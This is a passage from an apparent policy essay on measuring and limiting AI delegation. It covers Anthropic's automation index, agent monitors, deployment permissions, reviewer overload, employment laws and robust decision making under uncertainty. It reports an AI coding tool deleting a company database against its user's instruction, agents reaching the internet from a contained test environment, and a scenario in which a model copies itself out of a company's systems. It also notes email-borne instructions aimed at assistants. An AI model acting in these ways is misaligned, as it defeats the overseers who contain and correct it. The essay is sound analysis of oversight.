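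Anthropic also reports on itself, and its interests could push the figure up or down. A high figure could impress investors ahead of a share sale, and it supports Dario Amodei's case for slowing down. If a law placed burdens on companies with high figures, Anthropic would have a reason to report a low one. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor measures of this kind.

METR's outside review of a related question shows the value and limits of such access. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the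 cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, which is still better than having only the company's word.

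METR's findings also show that the amount of work AI does is only loosely connected to the speed of progress. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Some of the gap may be exaggeration. But if AI sped up 55 percent of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would still take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the former time. The work that people still do would limit the overall speed, so a rise in the index from 26 to 40 percent might change the speed of research a little or a great deal, depending on which tasks were handed to AI.

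Some of the remaining human work is hard to hand over. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the main research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents had proposed promising directions but abandoned them based on poor or artificial data, and they seldom changed course when something failed. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Even so, the test suggests that AI can take over a quarter of the tasks while taking over less than a quarter of the judgement.

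#### A share of work is not a loss of control

The index is weakest as a measure of whether people could still correct the AI. Claude might lead 80 percent of one department's work while experienced engineers check every result and could take over within a day. In another department, it might lead only 5 percent of the work, but that 5 percent could be the security monitoring, and the last person who understood it might have left. The danger would be greater in the second department despite its far lower index.

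Anthropic's figures on oversight partly fill this gap. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the roughly one billion actions that Anthropic analysed. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to a person.

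People therefore depend on AI to decide what they look at. That may be unavoidable with 30,000 agents, but supervision has largely passed to machines along with the research. The figures also measure only how much the monitors cover. Anthropic separately tested how much they catch, using simulated attacks. A more informative figure would be the share of deliberately planted mistakes that Claude's human supervisors notice and can repair.

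### Measures outside the laboratories

A measure of one company's research provides little evidence about hospitals, courts or banks. Kulveit and colleagues focus on human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and call for research to estimate how much of it people have lost. In the economy, the obvious first measure is labour's share of national income, which would fall if AI replaced workers on a large scale.

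Kulveit and colleagues point out that growth figures could hide the change, because people might become richer while their share of economic decisions shrank. A small fall in labour's share of income could also be mistaken for noise. By the time the fall was clear, many firms would already have reorganised around AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people expect machines to take over a task, companies stop training staff for it and students stop learning it before automation is complete. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. Declines in apprenticeships, junior vacancies and enrolment in professional courses could therefore give an earlier warning than wages do, and they also directly affect whether anyone will be able to take the work back. These declines can have other causes, since companies also cut junior hiring during recessions. Comparing occupations that are more and less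 exposed to AI would help separate the effect of AI from those causes.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to make more decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. A survey could ask companies what proportion of these decisions, weighted by the money involved, a person had made or seriously reviewed. This would be a much closer measure of human influence than the amount of AI software a company buys, but it would be hard to ensure that companies counted only serious reviews.

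The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index would have to combine such measures, and an average could hide a large loss in one area. For example, if five areas of life each start at 100 and human influence over one of them drops to 20, the average is still 84. The lowest score deserves more attention than the average if Kulveit and colleagues are right that a loss of influence in one area spreads to the others.

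The US Census Bureau already tracks the spread of AI through the economy by asking a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use it. The share reporting recent use to produce goods or services rose from under 4 percent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 percent two years later. The odds that a business reported such use doubled roughly every year and a half, compared with every five weeks in the example based on Anthropic's index. The survey's strengths are its frequency and its independence from the AI companies.

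However, the survey counts companies rather than the work they hand over to AI. A firm where one clerk uses a chatbot to draft letters gives the same answer as a firm where agents run the warehouse. The insurance company whose agents went from settling small claims to making most of its decisions would have answered yes both in the first month and two years later. The survey can show roughly how many organisations have begun to delegate, but a more detailed measure would have to track what happens inside them.

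### What a useful signpost needs

A signpost is an indicator that people watch to know when to change a plan, so it has to move early enough to leave time for the change. Public information about AI can be late. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence for a lasting acceleration at Anthropic looks doubtful if one counts only released models and becomes clear once METR adds the internal ones, so people outside the company could not have plotted that trend.

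In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration (two years of progress in one). On 10 November, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of existing models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document dated the day before had said that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and acting on the forecast is safer. If Anthropic had waited for a model to demonstrate the acceleration, that model would already have been helping to build its successor.

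A signpost must also be hard to game, particularly once money depends on it. A company could easily lower its automation index by requiring an engineer to type "continue" halfway through each task, which a lenient judge might count as collaboration even though nobody had checked anything. Payroll records, hours of review and the results of surprise tests are harder to manipulate than a description of who led the work. Outsiders should also choose the sample and keep the scoring method constant, or publish results from both the old and new methods when it changes.

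Finally, there must be an agreed response to a change in the index. Anthropic has tied its acceleration threshold to stronger protection against model theft and closer monitoring of its own development, but no value of the automation index triggers a comparable response. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports a newer Anthropic rule that a newly trained model which advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days, except on safety. The rule applies when such a model arrives, regardless of how much of the work Claude already leads.

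In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues propose that governments set thresholds in advance for the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Above those thresholds, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development, although a duty to publish does not by itself oblige anyone to act on those signs.

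A test of people's ability to correct AI could meet all three needs. Every three months, outside evaluators might pick 20 recent tasks that Claude had led, plant a mistake in each, and ask the responsible staff to find and repair it without Claude's help. If the staff failed on five or more, the department would hand no more work to Claude until it passed. Staff who can correct 90 percent of such mistakes would fail the test by chance about 4 times in 100, while staff who can correct only 60 percent would fail about 95 times in 100. The test could reveal a loss of skill while there was still time to train people, whereas a rise in the share of work led by AI cannot. The evaluators would need to choose the week themselves, because a department that knew the date could call in its best engineers.

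## Limits on what AI systems may decide

Measuring delegation can warn people that they are losing control, but it doesn't stop them from delegating more. Limits stop further delegation by keeping an AI system away from certain equipment and data or by reserving a decision for a person. They are mainly a precaution against gradual loss of control, but they also help against abrupt loss, since a system that goes wrong can do less harm if it has access to less.

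### Limits on one system

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has published a method for limiting what AI systems may decide. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) first grades loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. The researchers searched 130 publications, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the economic damage for only 12.

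"Deviation" is the mildest kind of loss of control. It causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies, and people can easily contain it. In one example, an AI coding tool deleted a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it at a high cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. The other four end in human extinction, which is "strict" loss of control.

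Stix and colleagues grade severity and persistence with the same damage estimate, a weakness that matters for gradual loss. Their scale cannot separate an accident that does great damage but ends in a day from one that does little damage but can never be undone. It would not register the insurance company whose agents came to make most of its decisions, because the company suffered no damage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that people can lose control so slowly that nobody can say when it happened, but they leave human disempowerment out of their study.

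Their method for preventing loss of control is more useful than the grading. Experts disagree about which abilities make a model dangerous, and at what level, so the method restricts the model's surroundings instead. Whoever installs a system examines its deployment context (what job it does and where), its affordances (what it can technically reach) and its permissions (what it may do with what it reaches). For instance, an AI system with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

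Context comes first because the risk a system poses depends on what it is used for. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps choose targets. Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as likely high-stakes settings. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

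They apply the method to an assistant that summarises and answers a person's email. The inbox is an ordinary one, so they accept the context and then consider what the assistant can access.

| Proposed access | Problem | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | The assistant doesn't need it to answer email | Remove it |
| Deleting emails | The user could lose correspondence for good | Allow archiving only |
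| Files on the user's computer | The assistant might attach a confidential file | Open one folder that only the user can fill, or have the user approve each email |
| The whole inbox | The assistant might tell one person what another wrote | Show it only the current conversation |
| Calendar | The assistant might reveal private appointments | Show it only which times are free |
| Downloading attachments | A file might contain malicious software | Block downloads, or allow only small files of safer types |

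The best argument for the method is that most of these limits inconvenience the user very little. The user would also repeat the exercise after switching to a more capable model or starting to receive more sensitive mail.

But even without internet access, the assistant can still write to anyone with an email address. The example also leaves out attackers, who might send the user a message containing instructions for the assistant. The user could reduce the risk by allowing replies only to existing contacts. Approving every email would reduce it further, but only while the user reads the drafts, and many people would stop after several hundred harmless ones.

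Such limits also depend on the equipment that enforces them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the public internet from a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last. Companies will be able to earn more by giving capable systems wider access, and future systems may persuade people to grant it or find ways around the restrictions. Society would then be in what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control. Because nobody can rule out a malfunction, they expect this state to end badly in most cases.

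Limits on what AI systems may decide would be well worth having if they cut the annual risk of losing control to a tenth, even if they could never remove it. If the chance of a loss of control were 1 percent a year, the chance over 50 years would be about 39 percent, compared with about 5 percent at 0.1 percent a year.

### Decisions reserved for people

Some limits apply to a decision rather than to an AI system. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and not legally binding, and it included no way to check compliance.

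The statement was still an unusual agreement on AI between rivals. They could reach it because neither country makes money by handing launch decisions to a machine, and each has reason to fear an accident in the other's system. However, the statement covers only the final decision. A president might have only a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If an AI system had analysed the radar data and classified the attack as real, the president would formally decide but would have little basis for disagreeing.

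On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use that output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system.

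The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software examines timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A manager checks the personnel file and sees that she was on legally protected leave, so the company cannot use the report to dismiss her. The check works because the file contains information the software didn't take into account.

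The law doesn't guarantee that the manager will open the file. The manager may corroborate a decision using the same data that the software used, so timecards with mistakes could confirm a score based on those mistakes. An earlier version of the bill would have required a human reviewer to investigate independently, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The law also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer who claims that the software was only one of several considerations might avoid both the check and the notice.

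The law is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad, as Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. The vetoed bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the narrower bill, and the state's labour federation sponsored it. It passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to McNerney's office.

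Newsom signed other laws that affect delegation. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another requires employers who carry out mass layoffs because of automation to state how many workers and which of their tasks they are replacing. The state will publish summaries of these notices, which could become a useful record of where delegation is spreading.

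The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more decisions but reserves fewer of them for people. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. In general, though, it requires that someone be able to intervene, so a bank could meet this standard even if its staff approved every decision the system made.

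These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies had reasonably objected that the technical standards were not ready. But they will keep delegating decisions to AI in the meantime, and by December 2027 some may have no experienced staff left to oversee the systems.

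### What reviewers do when the work multiplies

Laws like these assume that a human reviewer still decides something. The best evidence on whether this is true comes from programming, where companies keep detailed records of who checked what. Programmers propose changes to a company's software in "pull requests", which colleagues traditionally read before the changes are made.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main analysis compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, using as a control colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

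By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI had written about 90 percent of them. The number of developers had also grown, so total pull requests had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
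| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Despite these percentages, reviewers did more careful reviewing than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. People wrote comments on about 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The company kept its reviewers but lost much of its oversight because pull requests increased faster than people could review them.

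The effect on quality is less clear. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that undid earlier ones, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that appear months later and code that nobody understands well enough to repair, so they do not show that much of the old human review was unnecessary. Programmers also learn how a system works by reviewing one another's changes, so a company could lose the ability to take work back from AI long before its error rate rose.

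He and colleagues studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it, so its experience is probably more extreme than most. Public code shows a somewhat similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without signs of AI throughout the period, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active contributors probably accounted for most of it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automated most heavily, the review rate fell below 30 percent. The same group's rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had such tools.

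*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of the agent-written changes in popular public projects, although project owners may read a change without leaving a trace. AI agents also wrote 72 percent of the review comments. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. The two findings are compatible if people review a shrinking share of AI's work but examine that share closely.

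Having AI do the reviewing as well doesn't appear to solve the problem. Of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Interviews suggested that developers turned to these tools because they already had too much to review, and the study found no sign that the tools had removed the overload.

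#### An experiment with radiologists

People can defer to a machine even when they have time to study a case, so volume is only part of the difficulty. In an experiment reported in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, and the radiologists believed an AI system had made the suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

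When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20 percent of the time, the middle group 25 percent, and even the most experienced only 46 percent.

The experiment was small, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so doctors might take more care in practice. But 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, which should have made the radiologists suspicious. A system that errs once in a thousand cases would give its overseers much less reason to stay alert.

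The experiment also suggests which decisions people can usefully reserve for themselves. An employer with 1,000 staff may dismiss a few dozen people a year, and a manager can spend an afternoon on each case. But if an insurer settled 10,000 claims a day and 20 employees reviewed them all in an eight-hour day, they would have just under a minute per claim. If a law required a human signature on every claim, the employees would probably sign without making a real decision. If they reviewed a random sample of 200 claims instead, they could spend 48 minutes on each.

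A law that reserves a decision for people could also limit the number of cases per reviewer, and regulators could test reviewers with planted mistakes, just as outside evaluators might test Claude's supervisors. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which code changes may go in without human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that people no longer read.

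### Limits on AI's overall influence

Even if a country reserved thousands of individual decisions for humans, AI systems could still run most of its economy. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also propose measures to limit how much influence AI accumulates. Regulators could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in particular fields, and limit AI systems' ability to own assets or take part in markets. Governments could tax revenue from AI at progressive rates and spend the money on income for citizens and on subsidies that keep people working in key sectors. Cultural norms could favour human judgement and discourage AI that is too autonomous or that nobody is accountable for.

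If an AI system could hold money and hire contractors, it could build up economic power without ever making a decision reserved for people. Banning AI systems from owning assets would address this by leaving a human or a company legally responsible for every asset, although that owner might simply do whatever the system advised.

A tax meant to keep people in their jobs would have to rise as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $10,000. A tax of $40,000 on the system would make the two equally expensive. If the system's price then fell to $1,000, the tax would have to rise to $49,000, or 49 times the price, to have the same effect. Governments are unlikely to sustain a rate like that, and companies would try hard to avoid it. A lower tax could still raise money for citizens, but it wouldn't keep the clerk in the job. Kulveit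 and colleagues acknowledge that the more value any limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect most such limits to be stopgaps while researchers look for something better.

Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts their account of the danger but doubts most of their remedies. He would try the tax but expects people to disguise AI income as their own, since many will be working under AI direction anyway. He thinks an AI system barred from owning assets could find a person to hold them on its behalf. Human overseers might know that they make worse decisions than the machine and that their employer will replace them if they slow it down. He sees little chance that norms will hold against strong financial incentives unless people can detect and punish violations.

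### Whether countries could keep the limits

Mowshowitz also objects that all these measures would require too much cooperation. Many people think governments and companies could never agree to pause the development of AI. He argues that stopping its deployment is "a way harder problem", because countries, firms and individuals all compete and will want to use AI wherever it works better. He expects that stopping deployment would take coordination on an unprecedented scale, and far more intrusive rules than preventing the development of such systems.

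Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the richest economies might be those whose citizens had lost the most influence. This resembles the argument that rivals would not stop, but it applies to every industry instead of a handful of AI companies.

A pause in AI development needs nearly everyone to comply, because one company that ignores it may build the dangerous system by itself. Limits on deployment still help when only some comply. If 70 percent of a country's hospitals keep doctors who can work without AI, the country still has most of its doctors when it needs them. A country can also benefit from its own limits even if no other country adopts any.

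Competition across borders is weak in many of the fields where human judgement matters most. A patient having a heart attack in Fresno can't choose a cheaper hospital abroad, and a defendant can't move his trial to a foreign court. Every hospital in California faces the same state law, so none loses business to a Californian rival by obeying it. Limits also have organised supporters, such as the unions behind SB 947 and the professions whose licences give them a stake in keeping the work.

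The reply is much less convincing for armed forces and for industries that trade internationally, such as software, finance and manufacturing. It also doesn't cover competition within a country between people who use AI heavily and people who don't. The company that He and colleagues studied lost much of its human review while pursuing a target it had set for itself, without being forced to by a foreign rival.

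SB 947 partly supports each side. California enacted it while the federal bills on emergency shutdowns stalled, so limits on use can be easier to pass than powers over development. But Newsom rejected the broader version, and the law he signed probably costs employers little, so it is weak evidence that voters and officials would accept a limit that made their hospitals or companies noticeably more expensive.

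Slower development would make such limits easier to keep. The cost of reserving work for people depends on how far AI outperforms them and how cheap it is, and a slowdown would make both change more gradually. Governments that fail to agree on a pause will therefore face stronger pressure to abandon their limits on deployment and have less time to learn which ones work.

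## Planning without agreed probabilities: robust decision making

Precautions against abrupt and gradual loss of control compete for the same money, staff and political attention. Experts disagree about how likely either kind of loss of control is and how well the precautions would work.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. *Tough enough?* (2022), by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad, sets out a scale of uncertainty from the policy analyst Warren Walker and his colleagues. At the shallowest level, statistics describe the uncertainty well, as when a car insurer works from past accidents. At the next level, people can list what might happen but cannot assign probabilities.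 Below that, they know that they lack a sound basis even for the list, and at the deepest level they are unaware of their own ignorance.

Loss of control over AI probably belongs on the two middle levels. The abrupt and gradual scenarios provide a rough list, but the mechanisms behind them are poorly understood. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found only "weak plausibility" for most components of active loss of control. It treats this as a reason to keep studying the problem, since the possible harm is much larger than the cost of research. But the same reasoning would justify studying almost any frightening possibility, and it doesn't show how a government should divide its budget.

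### Starting from the plan

Conventional planners start with a forecast and choose the plan that suits it best. Lempert and his co-authors describe two ways this goes wrong. People argue about the forecast instead of discussing the options, or they trust the forecast and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. In robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed around 2000, analysts instead start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails.

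1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the options and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different set of assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The participants weigh the trade-offs. They either revise the options and repeat the process or settle on a plan.

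In 2007 RAND tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on a 75 percent increase in groundwater use and a 600 percent increase in recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures up to 2030 and found that it failed in 120 of them, counting as a failure any future in which costs were at least 20 percent above the original estimate.

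The failures had three conditions in common. Rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain reaching the region's aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Costs rose sharply only if all three happened together. The managers therefore had to decide whether this combination was plausible enough to prepare for, which they could do without agreeing on a climate forecast. Even local customers who doubted climate change could take part in that discussion.

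RAND also used the method when Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero, so RAND didn't have to predict exactly how much a future Congress would pay. Congress renewed the guarantee.

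The conditions analysts find are usually a simplification. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes another Californian water study with 16 uncertain factors and 500 simulated futures. An algorithm reduced the failures to two groups of conditions involving only three factors. These groups contained 75 percent of the failures, but the plan did well enough in nearly 40 percent of the futures inside them. Officials got a description they could remember, but it was less accurate. A similar summary for AI would also miss some failures, perhaps including irreversible ones.

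### Plans that change course

RAND tested an inexpensive improvement to the water agency's plan. The agency would make the same initial investments, but would compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a preset level. This reduced the number of futures in which the plan failed from 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose an adaptive plan that added recycling and stored more water from wet years, and this plan failed in 25 futures.

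Helgeson explains how planners design such a plan, using a study of Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam. A new runway was certain to make more noise, so the managers could pay for insulation immediately. KLM might move its main hub to Paris, so they could attract other airlines beforehand to limit the damage. They could also monitor aircraft emissions and charge polluting planes higher landing fees if emissions rose by more than 10 percent. Here emissions are the signpost, a rise of more than 10 percent is the trigger, and the higher fee is the prepared response.

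Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues published in 2013, combines these elements with a map of possible sequences of actions. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting their goal and which other actions would still be available at that point. The map often looks like a railway plan, with places to change lines and some dead ends. It helps with decisions about delegating work to AI because it shows which early choices rule out later ones. For example, a hospital that delegates work to AI and dismisses its experienced staff can no longer return that work to people.

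Suppose a benefits agency has 50 people reviewing decisions made by AI, each for 150 hours a month. If a serious review takes half an hour, they can review every decision only while the caseload stays at or below 15,000 a month. Hiring and training more reviewers takes four months. If the caseload grows by 1,000 decisions a month, the agency must start hiring when it reaches 11,000. If the caseload grows by 2,500 a month, the agency must start at 5,000, and a trigger fixed at 11,000 would go off far too late. A trigger for delegation to AI should therefore depend on how fast the signpost is moving as well as its level.

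Adaptive plans suit gradual loss of control better than abrupt loss. In an abrupt loss, the signposts that trigger an action may change only when it is too late to prepare one, so the action has to be ready beforehand. Competition makes this worse, because companies have reason to keep their most revealing results secret for as long as they can.

### A worked example with invented losses

Suppose a government can spend its whole budget on crisis options, spend it all on tracking and limits, or split it between the two. The numbers below are invented, and a higher loss means more harm. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs.

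| Strategy | Loss if abrupt | Loss if gradual | Regret if abrupt | Regret if gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis options only | 30 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tracking and limits only | 80 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Mixture | 45 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Whichever future occurs, the mixture is close to the best choice, though never the best itself. A government that wanted to keep its largest regret small would choose it, and could do so without estimating any probabilities.

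Probabilities can still help identify when the mixture is a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a loss of control would be abrupt. The expected loss is 80 − 50*p* for crisis options only and 30 + 50*p* for tracking and limits only. The mixture loses 45 in either case, so it beats crisis options when *p* is below 0.7 and beats tracking and limits when *p* is above 0.3. Two officials who put the chance of an abrupt loss of control at 35 and 65 percent should both choose the mixture, despite their sharp disagreement. An official who is 90 percent sure it would be abrupt should choose crisis options only instead of the mixture.

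David Robalino and Robert Lempert did a similar analysis of climate policy, described by Mogensen and Thorstad. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did better than the tax alone when there was a moderate or high chance both of severe climate damage and of technologies improving or spreading as more people adopt them.

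A government could also start with tracking and limits and switch to crisis options if a signpost pointed to abrupt loss of control. Suppose the switch reduces the loss from 80 to 40 if the warning comes in time, and does nothing otherwise. The warning would then have to come in time seven times out of eight to match the mixture under abrupt loss of control.

#### Half the money

Suppose the government announces the mixture but provides only half the money, so that neither part works properly and the mixture loses 70 in either future. Its largest regret is 40, still smaller than the 50 for each pure strategy. A planner who looked only at regret would therefore choose it, while one who compared expected losses would reject it.

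| Probability of abrupt loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis options only | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| Tracking and limits only | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Fully funded mixture | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Half-funded mixture | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

At every probability, at least one pure strategy has an expected loss of 55 or less, so no belief about the future would justify the half-funded mixture. Refusing to estimate the odds wouldn't justify it either, because the government could toss a coin to choose between the pure strategies, and its expected loss would be 55 whether the danger turned out to be abrupt or gradual.

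The coin flip could leave the country with a loss of 80, which might mean that people never regain control. That is a good reason to avoid the pure strategies, but an outcome that bad should be assigned a loss higher than 80. If the loss were 200 and the fully funded mixture were unavailable, the half-funded mixture would have the lowest expected loss for any *p* between about 0.24 and 0.76. The case for a weak mixture therefore depends on how much worse the worst outcome is, and its supporters should say so openly.

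The example also shows why planners need to know how much benefit a partly funded investment delivers. A shutdown procedure that reaches only four of the five cloud companies running a model leaves the model running. Training 50 of the 100 reviewers needed probably delivers roughly half the benefit. When investments work only if they are complete, spreading a small budget evenly can leave a country with several unfinished projects and little protection. Finishing one before starting the next would usually be better, even though the country is exposed to the other danger in the meantime.

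### Registries and simulated futures

Mengesha comes closest to applying these ideas to AI companies. He thinks their safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and barely consider what several organisations would do together if prevention failed. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, for which an independent panel with rotating members would choose a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would then compare the plans to find gaps and overlaps.

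Mengesha's examples of cases that existing policies don't cover include a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself. The developer might plan for cloud companies to find and delete the copies, while the cloud companies might plan to wait for a court order. Neither plan looks unreasonable by itself, and the authority could find the conflict before an emergency. Companies that filed good plans might get lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power.

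The registry would test whether plans are compatible but would not measure how well they work. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. Mengesha notes that ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and that a trigger that goes off wrongly damages their credibility. He would let the authority restrict access to the plans, which should help protect commercial secrets but would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a plan was serious.

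Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, applies adaptive planning to ministries, courts and other public bodies. He wants arrangements that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. Public bodies would set in advance the conditions that would automatically trigger stricter access rules, independent review or a suspension, and would review the whole arrangement every three or six months. He hasn't tested the framework on a real institution, and he doesn't say how an agency should choose the conditions.

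Neither proposal includes the second step of robust decision making, which is to test the options by computer across many possible futures. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and values it for revealing side effects and adaptive responses rather than for prediction. Advocates have since proposed building an open-source model of AI governance that think tanks could adapt. The model would generate tens of thousands of futures, with events such as a blockade of Taiwan, and identify the groups of futures in which a policy fails. Software for such analysis already exists. RAND's tabletop exercises show how officials argue in one imagined crisis, while a simulation could show whether their preferred response would still work in a thousand slight variations of that crisis.

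One weakness of the proposal is that if many organisations plan with versions of the same model, they will share its mistakes, whereas organisations that plan separately tend to make different ones. Companies could also use a public model to anticipate what their critics will do.

### Computed models of loss of control

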